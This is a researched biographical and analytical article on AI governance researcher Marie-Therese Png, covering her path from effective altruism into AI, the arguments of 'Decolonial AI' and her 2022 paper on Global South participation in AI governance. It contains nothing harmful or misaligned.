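# Marie-Therese Png: education, career and research on AI governance

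## Who is Marie-Therese Png, and how did she come to work on AI?

Marie-Therese Png is a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford department that studies the internet and its effects on society. She works on AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Her best-known publication is *Decolonial AI* (2020), written with Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac. It uses decolonial theory, which traces colonial patterns of power in present institutions and seeks to undo them, to try to foresee how AI will affect people. Another of her papers, from 2022, is about the role of poorer countries in AI governance. Her recent research is on the AI supply chain: the mining, refining, chip-making, data centres and human labour on which AI systems depend.

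In all of this work, Png asks who decides how AI develops and who suffers when it does harm. She has worked with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at the United Nations. She entered the field through the AI safety community, whose assumptions she later criticised.

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social effects of AI systems, such as unfair treatment, surveillance and exploitation. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The two fields overlap but have tended to attract different people and focus on different problems. An AI ethics researcher might test whether software that scores criminal defendants treats Black defendants more harshly, while an AI safety researcher might ask whether a system far more capable than its makers would let them correct it. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour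 fit human values, which raises the question of whose values. The Global South is a loose name for poorer, mostly formerly colonised countries, and the Global North for richer, more powerful ones. Png treats both as mixed groups with unclear borders.

### Career outline

Png has given two first-person accounts of how she came to work on AI. One is *Marie-Therese Png*, a question-and-answer profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It was part of a series on women working in AI, climate science, weapons policy and related fields. The profile is undated, but the institute's index to the series, *Women for the Future*, lists it under 28 March 2019. The other account is her contribution to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, a survey of the field with short pieces by many researchers.

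The rest comes from three short biographies, each titled *Marie-Therese Png*. The Oxford Internet Institute's page gives the start of her doctorate. Her later affiliations are covered by the pages from Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. Such biographies are reliable on posts but poor on dates, so the order of several stages of her career is known, but not their exact dates.

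| When | What | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Years unpublished | Degree in Human Sciences, Oxford | Order only |
| Years unpublished | Master's degree, Harvard | Order only |
| Before the doctorate | A year as an AI policy research associate between Harvard and the MIT Media Lab | Order only, from Png's account in the Future of Life Institute profile |
| October 2018 | Start of the DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD | Documented by the Oxford Internet Institute |
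| 2018–19 | Internship at DeepMind | Png places it in the first year of her doctorate; exact months unpublished |
| 2019 | Technology adviser at the United Nations | Year documented in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* |
| July 2020 | *Decolonial AI* | Documented |
| 2022 | Paper on the Global South and AI governance | Documented |
| Dates unpublished | Research post at the Institute for Advanced Study | Earlier than her current Data & Society biography, which puts it in the past |
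| Dates unpublished | Affiliate of Data & Society | Current role, start unknown |

Png did her DeepMind internship during her doctorate. By late March 2019, less than six months after starting at Oxford, she was describing a project with DeepMind as recent work. Her connection with the company continued. Another version of her Oxford Internet Institute profile lists her as a part-time student who also consults for Google DeepMind and advises Cohere, a company that builds language models, on social impact. The profile is undated, but it mentions her 2022 paper, so it is unlikely to be much older than that. Part-time study probably partly explains why the doctorate she began in 2018 is still in progress.

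### Oxford, poverty and existential risk

Png's first degree was in Human Sciences at Oxford, according to *Marie-Therese Png*, a biography from the International Curators Forum, an arts organisation. The course combines biology, including genetics, evolution and ecology, with anthropology and other social sciences. This fits Png's own description of a dual degree in the biological and social sciences, and the Oxford Internet Institute's mention of a background in ecology. In her *State of AI Ethics Report* piece, she says her interests moved from evolutionary biology to biotechnology, then neuroscience, and finally AI. She adds that in each field she looked at how the applied sciences have erased or injured particular groups of people.

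She came to AI, however, through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Png told the Future of Life Institute that she came to the movement because she cared about reducing poverty, one of its earliest causes. But effective altruists also give a good deal of attention to existential risks, the dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and many of them rank advanced AI among the worst. A student who came to the movement because of poverty could therefore become interested in AI through it.

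Png describes roughly this path. She joined a student group on existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, and there began to think about how unevenly the benefits and risks of new technologies fall on different people. This differed slightly from the usual approach. Researchers on existential risk generally ask how likely a catastrophe is for humanity as a whole, which reveals little about who is harmed first or who benefits in the meantime. Anyone who starts from the problem of poverty is likely to notice this omission, because poverty is a matter of distribution.

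### Harvard and the MIT Media Lab

Png took a master's degree at Harvard. She describes it as a study of "intergroup neurocognition", or how the mind and brain deal with membership of one's own and other people's groups. The International Curators Forum describes the subject as the cognition of racial prejudice. Neither gives the year, the degree's formal name or a thesis title.

Png writes in the Future of Life Institute profile that she came away from the degree focused on the idea that social dominance and group identity help produce inequity in new technology. That idea matters more for her later work than the degree itself. Psychologists use "social dominance" to mean the ranking of social groups and people's readiness to support such rankings. Png applies the idea to the design, development, deployment and governance of technology.

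The list of stages matters because engineers could measure and correct prejudice in the finished system if it came only from bad data. If it also comes from the loyalties and blind spots of the people who choose what to build, and of those who later write the rules, then who those people are is part of the problem, and testing the finished product can't settle it. Png states this idea in a single sentence and offers no evidence for it in the profile. Laboratory work on how individuals perceive other groups does not by itself show how companies and regulators behave. Still, this idea led her from psychology to a question about power, and her later papers argue for it mainly from history and institutions.

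After the master's degree, she spent a year as an AI policy research associate between Harvard and the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She does not name the project. It may have been the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the Media Lab shared with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society in this period, but nothing in her own accounts or her biographies connects her to it. Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022) covers the initiative, which had raised $26 million by 2017. Its stated purpose was to have automation and machine learning developed in ways that uphold fairness, human autonomy and justice.

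### Between AI ethics and AI safety

During that year Png got to know two bodies of research, AI safety and Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Researchers in the latter study whether automated decisions treat people fairly, who answers for those decisions, and whether outsiders can find out how a system reached them. She told the Future of Life Institute that her doctorate falls between the two fields and examines geographic and epistemic representation in AI governance and ethics. This means which countries take part, and whose knowledge and ways of reasoning count once they do. Her project with DeepMind at the time applied the same concern to value alignment for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

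Her advice to newcomers gives some idea of how she moved between the two camps. She recommends the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, and reports from the Future of Humanity Institute. She also recommends conference videos from the fairness researchers and reports from AI Now, an institute known for its criticism of the technology industry.

Png asked for four changes in how the two fields work. The first was to connect the long-term concerns of AI safety with the near-term social problems of AI ethics, with research on how the future builds on the present. Such research might cover her own worry about "locking in" global inequality. Lock-in is an idea from safety research that a powerful technology could fix some state of affairs in place for a very long time. Png applies it to the existing imbalance of power between countries. If advanced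 AI mostly benefits those who are already ahead, a present injustice becomes a long-term one, so even someone who cares only about the distant future has a reason to care about it now.

She also wanted clearer shared definitions of AI ethics, AI safety and their branches, which in her view overlap but which people in the field often confuse. This fits with the call for a bridge, because two groups that use the same word for different things can go years without noticing that they disagree.

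Third, she asked researchers to be more doubtful about neutrality and the possibility of "universal values", and to examine their own norms and worldviews. This bears directly on value alignment, because engineers who set out to align a system with human values have to choose where those values come from, and engineers who believe the values are universal will not see that they are making a choice. Png's own position seems to need at least one widely applicable value, which is that the benefits of AI should be shared fairly across the world. She does not address this difficulty in the profile. Her request does not contradict that value, though, since she asks researchers to criticise the notion of universal values and does not claim that there are none.

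The last of the four was a better understanding of who bears the harm, within societies and between them. Many organisations say they want AI to be globally beneficial, and Png asks, "Beneficial for who?" She also asks whose values and norms AI is being aligned with.

Png makes her sharpest criticism when asked what she dislikes about her work. She says AI safety research can feel remote from practice and from harms people already suffer. She thinks extreme natural disasters and genocides in the Global South bear directly on the study of existential risk, yet the debate seems to overlook them. She does not explain the connection. A defender of the field would probably answer that governments and aid agencies already work on present disasters, while almost nobody works on human extinction, which would also prevent all later generations from existing. That may justify how the field divides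 its time, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring societies that have been through catastrophe, since catastrophe is what the field studies. Png is also uneasy about who does this research. Safety researchers concern themselves with the whole course of civilisation, and she suggests they may be too small and unrepresentative a community to settle it.

In the same profile, Png still calls AI safety "an incredibly consequential field" and says she is grateful to contribute to it. She praises the community's sincerity and its willingness to change its mind on evidence. She also uses the vocabulary of effective altruism. She describes her area as important and neglected, two of the movement's standard tests for choosing a cause, and regrets how hard it is to know what would have happened without a given piece of research. Her case for bringing in women and people of colour relies on another of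 the movement's ideas, replaceability, the question of whether someone else would have done the same work anyway. She argues that for people from under-represented groups the answer is often no, because without them their concern would be nobody's main focus.

Png's emphasis had shifted by the time she wrote for AI ethics readers in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*. There she says that closeness to systemic oppression drew her to the work, and she places herself mainly among activist and professional networks such as Black in AI and Radical AI. She had also helped to organise the Resistance AI Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop took no corporate money, was open to the public, and accepted art and poetry alongside academic papers. She still mentions effective altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, but as where she started. She also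 writes that she has grappled with the risk that people in positions like hers become complicit in a harmful status quo and help others to co-opt marginalised voices.

There is little evidence that the two accounts reflect a switch from one camp to the other. The 2019 profile already gives her field as AI safety, critical data studies and decolonial theory. In 2021 she was still asking for connections between research areas, and she recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, because it connects the two communities. The Oxford Internet Institute continues to list both AI ethics and AI safety among her research interests.

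## What did she do with DeepMind, and what does "Decolonial AI" argue?

Png's biographies describe her connection with DeepMind differently. One Oxford profile lists her as a consultant, while in another the Oxford Internet Institute calls her a former "Google DeepMind Scholar". Data & Society and the Institute for Advanced Study mention earlier work at DeepMind but give no job title.

Png's biographies don't make clear what "Scholar" means. At Oxford, a DeepMind Scholar is normally a student whose scholarship the company funds. DeepMind set up such a scheme in 2018 for graduate students from under-represented groups, and each scholar also got a mentor from the company, according to the University of Oxford's *Closing the diversity gap in computer science*. But those scholarships were in computer science, with three more for doctoral students in engineering from 2019, and Png was in neither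 department. She may have had a scholarship under some other arrangement, or "Scholar" may be a loose title for her internship and consulting.

None of them places her in DeepMind's Ethics and Society team either. Her co-author William Isaac worked there, but *Decolonial AI* gives Oxford as Png's only affiliation. The paper also carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect their organisations' policies.

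The only DeepMind work Png has described is her 2019 project on geographic representation in value alignment. If a system learns mainly from the judgements of people in a few rich countries, it will probably absorb their moral assumptions and apply them everywhere. Png told the Future of Life Institute what the project was about but not what methods she used or what she found. The closest published equivalent is a short passage on AI safety in *Decolonial AI*.

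### The co-authors

Mohamed, Png and Isaac state in the journal version that they contributed equally, so the order of names says nothing about who did most.

Shakir Mohamed, a machine-learning researcher from South Africa, was then a senior research scientist at DeepMind. He also helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, a charity that builds AI skills and leadership across Africa. His Royal Society biography now lists him as a Director for Research at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, gave him its $25,000 award for AI that benefits humanity, citing his work on health records, weather forecasting and education as well as the Indaba.

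Isaac came to AI from political science. *Decolonial AI* cites a 2016 study he published with the statistician Kristian Lum on how predictive policing software can reproduce discriminatory patterns in police records. GovAI's short biography, *William Isaac*, describes his DeepMind post as research on the fairness and governance of AI systems. By 2025 he was a principal scientist and head of ethics research at the company.

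### Coloniality

The paper begins by discussing values, using a medical example. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a program widely used in American healthcare was biased against Black patients. The program chose people for extra care by predicting their health costs, which its makers treated as a measure of medical need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier. This bias could arise without anyone intending it, because the buyers' wish to control costs shaped the technical choice of what to predict.

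*Decolonial AI* traces choices of this kind to colonial rule. The authors describe historical colonialism as taking territory, exploiting its land and labour, and directly controlling its society. They use "coloniality" for the patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that continue after independence. They rely particularly on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who found these patterns in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. A country can have its own parliament and still trade, teach and do science largely on terms set by others.

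Decolonial theory studies these patterns in order to undo them. The authors focus on what they call structural decolonisation, which deals with economics, language, culture and thought, rather than on ending colonial rule over territory. They describe three versions of it. One is to reject the West as the model to imitate, as the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o did when he argued against English as the automatic language of teaching. A milder version is to keep existing knowledge and make room for other kinds beside it. The third is to ask where any piece of science came from, whose interests it serves and who had no say in it.

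"Decolonial AI" also uses two terms from the history of empire. The metropole is the centre of power, and the periphery is the places and people with less power, who may contest the centre's authority. A technology company can be a metropole, with its users at the periphery.

### Three harms and five sites

"Decolonial AI" divides the harms of AI into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. It looks for these in five "sites", areas of activity where a present inequality has a colonial history.

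Algorithmic oppression is the use of automated decision-making to extend one group's unjust power over another. The examples, all from before mid-2020, include predictive policing in Delhi, biometric identity schemes in India and Kenya, facial recognition that failed on Black faces, and hate-speech filters that marked Black and queer slang as toxic. Other researchers had already documented these cases. "Decolonial AI" adds a comparison between countries, which lets an analyst in Delhi or Nairobi start from something other than American ideas about race. The comparison is loose, though, because an identity database and a hate-speech filter fail in quite different ways, and a shared history of empire doesn't tell an engineer how to fix either.

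Algorithmic exploitation means that the industry takes unfair advantage of people, often those who are already marginalised. One example is ghost work, in which low-paid workers whom AI users never see label data. The authors accept that this work can bring economic development and flexible hours. But they object that companies can move it across borders to places with low pay and weak labour protection, many of them former colonies. They support one step of the argument by citing economic research that links present inequality to past colonial activity, but they do not count workers or compare wages themselves.

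Later research has filled part of that gap. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) includes a survey of 81 data workers, who reported short contracts, pay below national averages and routine overwork across different companies and countries. The researchers worked with an NGO and a union of African data workers, which probably helped them reach people who were afraid to speak but may also have brought in the most dissatisfied. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) adds that companies still usually outsource labelling to low-income countries, while small groups of researchers and practitioners write most of the categories that the labellers apply. The finding about categories is closer to the main point of the 2020 argument, because the people who write them decide what the system will treat as true.

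Algorithmic dispossession occurs when policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands and take them away from the majority. One site is national policy and AI governance, where "Decolonial AI" mentions the refusal of India, Indonesia and South Africa to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit. Png took up this subject at length in her 2022 paper. The other site is international development, where "Decolonial AI" criticises projects that present AI as the answer to a complex social problem and treat the people concerned as passive recipients. The paper argues that developers should design such systems together with the communities that will live with them.

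### Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya

The fifth site, also classed as exploitation, is beta-testing, which means trying early versions of software on real users. Most beta-testing is harmless, but the authors object when a company tests abroad because its own country's law forbids the test or because the host country has few safeguards. They call this "ethics dumping", a term from research ethics for exporting harmful practices to poorer countries or vulnerable groups.

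Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that closed in 2018 after a scandal over its use of Facebook data. In their account, the firm developed and tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British campaigns. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. "Decolonial AI" adds that the tools interfered with the elections and damaged social cohesion.

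On the colonial reading, a British firm that tests political tools on Kenyans and Nigerians is continuing an old practice, and the gap in data law merely made it easier. Both countries are former British colonies, and historians have described how the empire used its colonies as a laboratory for new medical and scientific methods. A more ordinary complaint would be that Kenya and Nigeria needed better data laws. On that view, the problem was largely solved when Kenya passed one in 2019 and Nigeria did in 2023.

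"Decolonial AI" also asks why the firm's conduct became an international scandal only after it had affected Western democracies. A better law in Kenya would not make the world worry as much about elections outside the West.

This does add something, mainly about responsibility. A gap in Kenyan law is for Kenya to fix, but if the problem is that a British company exports its risks, Britain also has a duty and could, for instance, hold its companies to British standards wherever they work. "Decolonial AI" doesn't propose that rule, but the rule fits its questions about who is accountable and where injured people can seek redress.

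However, the example is weak proof that colonial history caused Cambridge Analytica's choices. Kenya voted in August 2017, after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, so that campaign cannot have been a rehearsal for either. Weak laws and paying clients might be enough to explain the firm's choice of countries. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with the firm's behaviour in countries that had equally weak laws but no colonial past. "Decolonial AI" does not make that comparison. The firm also had local backers in both countries, who do not obviously fit an account of a British centre and an African periphery.

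In another of the beta-testing cases, the data company Palantir tried out predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and the burden fell mainly on African Americans. "Decolonial AI" connects this with earlier medical experiments on Black Americans, including the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The historical parallel is serious, but including this case stretches the theory further, because "colonial" then covers racism within a single country as well as one country's power over another.

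### What the authors want AI researchers to do

"Decolonial AI" proposes three "tactics", so called because it does not claim to offer a complete solution. One of them, critical technical practice, comes from Philip Agre, who argued in 1997 that people who build AI should examine their own assumptions as part of the work. A team working this way on the healthcare program would have asked, before writing any code, whether past spending was a fair measure of need.

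Reverse tutelage means that the centre learns from the periphery. The clearest example in "Decolonial AI" is a program that scored online comments for toxicity. The people it treated unfairly exposed its faults, and later versions improved. "Decolonial AI" also recommends written records of what a dataset contains and where a model works badly, so that outsiders have something specific to challenge.

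The last tactic is to renew "affective and political communities", which means building alliances strong enough to contest an AI system or get it withdrawn. The authors want developers to replace benevolence, in which they decide what would be good for others, with solidarity. They point to existing groups such as Data for Black Lives, Queer in AI and Mohamed's Indaba.

These tactics seem mild compared with Png's description of the aim. "We're trying to argue a proper ceding of power," she said in Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*. A company could document its models, hold dialogues and hire a more varied staff without giving up any important decision. *Decolonial AI* recognises this danger and warns against "predatory inclusion", but none of its tactics would force a company to give up power. It is also unclear what AI would look like if companies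 did. Png told Engadget she was unsure about questions such as whether decolonial AI would mean building a non-Western idea of fairness into an algorithm, and said the more pressing task was to decolonise the world as it is.

### Whose values, and whose safety?

The authors apply critical technical practice to AI safety, among other areas. Safety researchers call it a specification problem when a system does something different from what its designers wanted. The authors accept that this is a real problem, but ask who gets to decide what the system should do. They call for work on "social safety" alongside technical safety.

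They use the term loosely, but the healthcare program shows why the distinction matters. Its designers built it to predict costs, and it predicted them well. The harm came from that goal, so better technical alignment with the designers' wishes would not have helped the patients.

"Decolonial AI" finds a similar omission in the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. The principles covered autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI, but the paper argues that they failed to recognise that people in conflict zones in developing countries feel such dangers first. This is a more specific version of Png's earlier complaint that safety research overlooks catastrophes in the Global South.

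Whose values AI should follow has since become a familiar question at DeepMind. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the company whom the three authors cite and thank, argued in 2020 that choosing values for a machine is harder than getting the machine to follow them. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* describes a later 267-page report by Gabriel and his team, which treats alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society. Including society leaves room for social safety, but it does not by itself answer Png's geographical question, since a system used around the world affects many societies, which may want different things. There is no evidence that her work led to the report.

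### Criticism and later use

Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, ranked "Decolonial AI" 87th on its list of the most discussed research and commentary of 2020, according to RealKM Magazine. Such a ranking is little evidence of a paper's quality. The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group, chose the paper for a meeting in March 2024.

The paper's main weakness is its evidence. "Decolonial AI" uses cases picked to illustrate its theory and includes no measurements of its own, so it can't show how common these harms are or whether they are worse in former colonies than elsewhere. It also presents the theory as a tool for foresight but supports it mostly with past events. To test the theory, researchers could use it to predict where a new system is likely to do harm, then check whether those predictions were more accurate than ones based on an ordinary review of local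 law and poverty.

Some later researchers have applied similar ideas to narrower problems, which are easier to check. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) builds on the framework in "Decolonial AI". It argues that colonial governments ruled partly through language, and that speech software favouring colonial languages can carry the same ranking of languages into digital services. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) also cites "Decolonial AI" and designs tools for auditing AI with teachers in Hawai'i. Work in the same broad tradition includes *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of how online platforms prioritise colonial content, which can produce evidence against the theory in a way that a set of chosen examples can't.

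"Decolonial AI" warns that talk of centre and periphery can reduce real lives to crude pairs such as "the West and the rest". Research on caste shows how this could happen. For *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) asked a Google image model to show people with various Indian names eating, studying, praying and doing other everyday things, alone and in pairs. From the 1,536 images, they concluded that the model reproduces a caste hierarchy, and that it does so through more than caste labels and surnames. Colonial surveys helped turn caste into fixed categories for the whole of India, but caste is much older than colonial rule. Someone who looked only for the effects of empire would miss this form of domination among Indians themselves. Singh and colleagues therefore combine decolonial ideas with specifically anti-caste ones.

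Other critics doubt that anyone can decolonise AI at all, including Mustafa Ali, whose work on decolonial computing the three authors cite. In *Decolonising Computing?*, a talk for the Open University, Ali explained that the question mark in the title reflected his ambivalence. He thinks people now assume too readily that they can decolonise anything, when they need to make the case each time.

Raziye Buse Çetin, a policy researcher who worked on a collective statement called the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, goes further. In a podcast interview, Radical AI's *What is Decolonial AI?*, she said that the statement was not an attempt to make AI better, and that people should always be able to refuse some uses of AI. She also suggested that little of AI might be left once it had been decolonised, because it already rests on colonial infrastructure and power. Mohamed, Png and Isaac are more hopeful.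 They think communities can adapt AI to their own purposes and even use it against colonial patterns, for example to expose unequal medical treatment. Çetin and the three researchers disagree partly about whether such uses can ever be independent of the unequal economy that supplies AI's data, materials and labour.

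## What did she do at the United Nations, and what does her research say about global AI governance?

Png advised the United Nations on technology in 2019, when its officials were working out how governments, companies and other groups should cooperate on digital matters, including AI. In 2022 she published a paper arguing that such processes can include poorer countries without changing who holds power.

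### The UN process

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. The other members included ministers from Botswana and the United Arab Emirates, a Google vice-president and a Kenyan campaigner for digital equality, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* reports that the panel received over 100 contributions through an open call and held regional discussions in Africa and Latin America.

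The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. It asked for AI systems whose decisions people can explain and answer for, and opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. More than 100 governments and organisations then sent comments or offered to help. Eight discussion groups, including one on AI, considered how to act on the recommendations. Guterres used their work in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020, which set goals such as safe and affordable internet access for everyone by 2030.

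The Roadmap also promised an envoy on technology, who would advise the UN's leaders and be the first point of contact for governments, companies and civil society. The envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 1 January 2025, according to its page *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. Its head is Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had helped run the panel's secretariat.

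### Png's post

According to her current Oxford Internet Institute profile, Png advised on technology from New York and led the work of designing and setting up a Digital Cooperation Office for the UN Secretary-General. She had a special focus on low- and middle-income member states, and specifically on their "strategic representation", according to another of the institute's profiles. This is close to the subject of her doctorate and of her DeepMind project in the same year.

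Other biographies describe the post differently. An author note in Boston Review lists her as a Technology Policy Advisor at the High-level Panel itself, while the International Curators Forum lists her as an adviser to the "Digital Cooperation Initiative". These may all be the same job. The panel finished its work in mid-2019 and another UN team took over the follow-up, so someone who was there for much of that year could have worked for both. The envoy's office did not yet exist, which suggests that Png worked on early plans for it.

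The months of her appointment are unpublished, but she had left by July 2020, when Engadget called her a former UN adviser. No public UN document seems to name her, so the description of her duties comes from short biographies, which people usually write themselves, and it is unclear which parts of the office's design were her work.

### The paradox of participation

Png's main work as sole author is *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), which she presented in Seoul at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In it, she criticizes "inclusive AI governance", the effort by international bodies to bring more countries and groups into discussions of AI rules. The bodies she names include UNESCO, the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the UN office she had helped to plan. She does not single out the UN office or mention having worked there,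 so the paper provides no evidence that the job led to her criticism.

These bodies want to correct a large imbalance. In an inventory Png cites, Europe and North America account for 58% of AI governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4%. Png thinks inviting more Africans can fail to correct this because of the "paradox of participation", a phrase she takes from research on international development, particularly a 1999 article by Frances Cleaver. Cleaver found little evidence that participation improved the lives of the most vulnerable people in the long run.

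The paradox is that an organisation can include people while the harms they suffer continue. It might invite delegates from every region and publish their comments while the same officials still choose the topics, control the budget and make the decisions. For example, a delegate at a meeting on explainable algorithms may have no chance to ask who owns the data centres in her country. Drawing on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, Png therefore judges inclusion by whether it redistributes resources, control of the agenda and the power to decide.

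The UN's process may be an example. In January 2022 a group of civil society organisations wrote to the UN about how it should appoint its technology envoy. APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders' Position Paper* (2022) says that many of them had contributed to the panel's consultations and joined the later discussion groups, and that they had already sent one paper on the envoy. They had been helping to shape the recommendations for years and still had to petition for a say in who would carry them out, though this doesn't prove that the UN ignored them.

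Png calls inclusion a first step, and she rejects the idea that poorer countries have merely received rules written elsewhere. She cites international relations scholars who found that these countries shaped international norms after independence, including by blocking proposals that would have harmed them. That history also suggests that participation works when participants have a vote, which governments have at the UN but civil society groups invited to consultations usually don't.

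### Four neglected concerns

Png identifies four groups of concerns that she thinks mainstream AI governance neglects. Rules about how a finished AI system behaves would do little about most of them.

**Infrastructure and regulatory monopolies.** A few companies and governments control much of the infrastructure, technical standards and patents that AI needs. Png cites a study of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, which connect their networks to those of local internet providers mainly in the Global North. More than twice as many countries in the South as in the North had no such connection point. Providers in those countries pay more to reach popular content, while the data that earns money flows north. Non-African telecoms companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres. Patent fees can also make it expensive to adapt imported technology to local conditions.

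Many governments respond by demanding "digital sovereignty", or control over their country's data and infrastructure. Png broadly supports this but warns that its value depends on who is sovereign. Indigenous peoples who claim control over data about their own communities and lands may be claiming it against the state.

Png uses the word "extraction" for both data and minerals. Technology companies offer many apps and services in poorer countries partly to collect as much data as they can. AI hardware also needs metals, and mining them can damage the places they come from. By 2022 researchers were paying more attention to the energy used in training AI models, but Png thought they still neglected the water and fuel that data centres use, electronic waste, and the obscure chain of companies between a mine and a computer.

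**Commercial exploitation.** Png repeats *Decolonial AI*'s criticism of beta-testing and adds the converse problem, that a company may bring in a system nobody has adapted to the country. For example, software trained on North American traffic or public health data could give bad advice in Central America or Africa.

**Data labour.** Png again discusses the ghost workers described in *Decolonial AI* and adds that some employers have withheld their pay. She argues that governance bodies dismiss these workers as unskilled and leave them out of expert discussions, even though the workers know how the industry treats them. She wants policymakers to learn from unions and from research projects such as Fairwork, which assesses working conditions on digital platforms.

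Png contrasts these concerns with the ones that dominate discussion in the North, such as runaway AI, autonomous weapons and biased algorithms. She wants AI governance to deal with both. Her contrast is slightly overstated, because the concerns she raises were already known in the North by 2022, even if they had little effect on policy. Some of her evidence about minerals comes from a report for the European Parliament, and one of her sources on the physical resources AI uses is Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, published by Yale.

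### Three roles for the Global South

Png proposes three formal roles for governments, researchers, companies and civil society groups from the Global South, who would help define those roles.

The first is to challenge rules that exclude them. Governments can contest trade agreements and patent law, while citizens can sue, campaign against facial recognition or reverse-engineer a system to find out how it works. Png's example is a lawsuit against Kenya's national digital identity system, brought by the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission. The Forum represents a minority whose members have long had trouble getting identity papers. The two groups argued that the system violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the system to continue only under proper regulations, and barred the government from collecting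 DNA and location data for it.

Png uses the case to show that governments and their citizens often want different things. This is a problem for her whole proposal, because if an international body gives Kenya more power, that power will normally go to the Kenyan government, which was the defendant.

The second role is to interpret harms, since people who live with a system may see dangers that outsiders miss. Png mentions South Africa's smart identity card, which reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them by race. A foreign engineer could check the card's security thoroughly and miss this. Png therefore favours standards that are comparable between countries over a single universal standard. But a government could appeal to local values to excuse weak protection, and the Kenyan campaigners themselves relied on rights that most countries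 recognise.

The third role is to supply other ways to govern. Png sorts these with a scheme from the media scholar Stefania Milan, according to whether people work inside, outside or beyond the institutions that hold power:

- **Inside** means sharing decisions with the people affected and making officials answer to them. Png points to programmes in Brazil, Mexico, India and the United States that gave citizens a direct part in matters such as public budgets and police reform. She also wants global AI initiatives to pay the civil society groups they consult, which often work for free. The Kenyan lawsuit would fit here too, although Png doesn't classify it.
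- **Outside** means alliances between countries of the Global South. The main examples are the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN. Png writes that such coalitions represent two-thirds of UN members and 55% of the world's population.
- **Beyond** means that people build alternatives or refuse a technology without waiting for any government. They might develop free software, resist surveillance or set up local businesses using data that the community owns.

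The categories are loose, since the Group of 77, for instance, does much of its bargaining within the UN. The scheme is still useful because the three approaches can achieve different things. A village can keep control of its own data without anyone's permission, but it can't change international patent law, as a coalition of governments might.

### How strong is the argument?

Png bases the paper on about 150 published works. She did no interviews or experiments and did not test her proposals. The programmes in Brazil and elsewhere suggest that citizens can share some decisions with officials, but those decisions were mostly about local services. It is uncertain whether the same methods would work for AI, where a few companies hold most of the expertise and can operate across borders.

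She also leaves open the hardest practical questions: who would choose a region's representatives, what would happen when they disagreed, and why powerful states and companies would accept a loss of control. Researchers could still apply her test of inclusion in a study by counting how many of the proposals that delegates from poorer countries make at international meetings reach the final text. They could then compare bodies that share control of the agenda with bodies that only consult.

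Png attributes the imbalance to coloniality. International law took shape partly under empire, and the first Industrial Revolution used labour and resources from the colonies. The countries that gained from this could then invest in later technologies and write the rules for them. She therefore distrusts forecasts like the claim that AI will add $13 trillion to world output by 2030, because a global total can hide who receives the money.

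This is a plausible partial explanation, but present wealth alone might explain much of the pattern. Rich countries have more AI companies and more officials to write policy, however they became rich. South Korea, where Png presented the paper, was a Japanese colony until 1945 and now has a large technology industry. She acknowledges that China suffered foreign invasion and now helps set technical standards for other countries. Scholars she cites disagree about whether China's investment in poorer countries is a new colonialism or an alternative to Western domination.

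### Is "Global South" a useful term?

China also shows the trouble with the term "Global South". Png accepts that it hides large differences and notes that rich countries contain poor and subjugated groups while poor countries have elites. She still uses the term because it helps people with similar problems act together.

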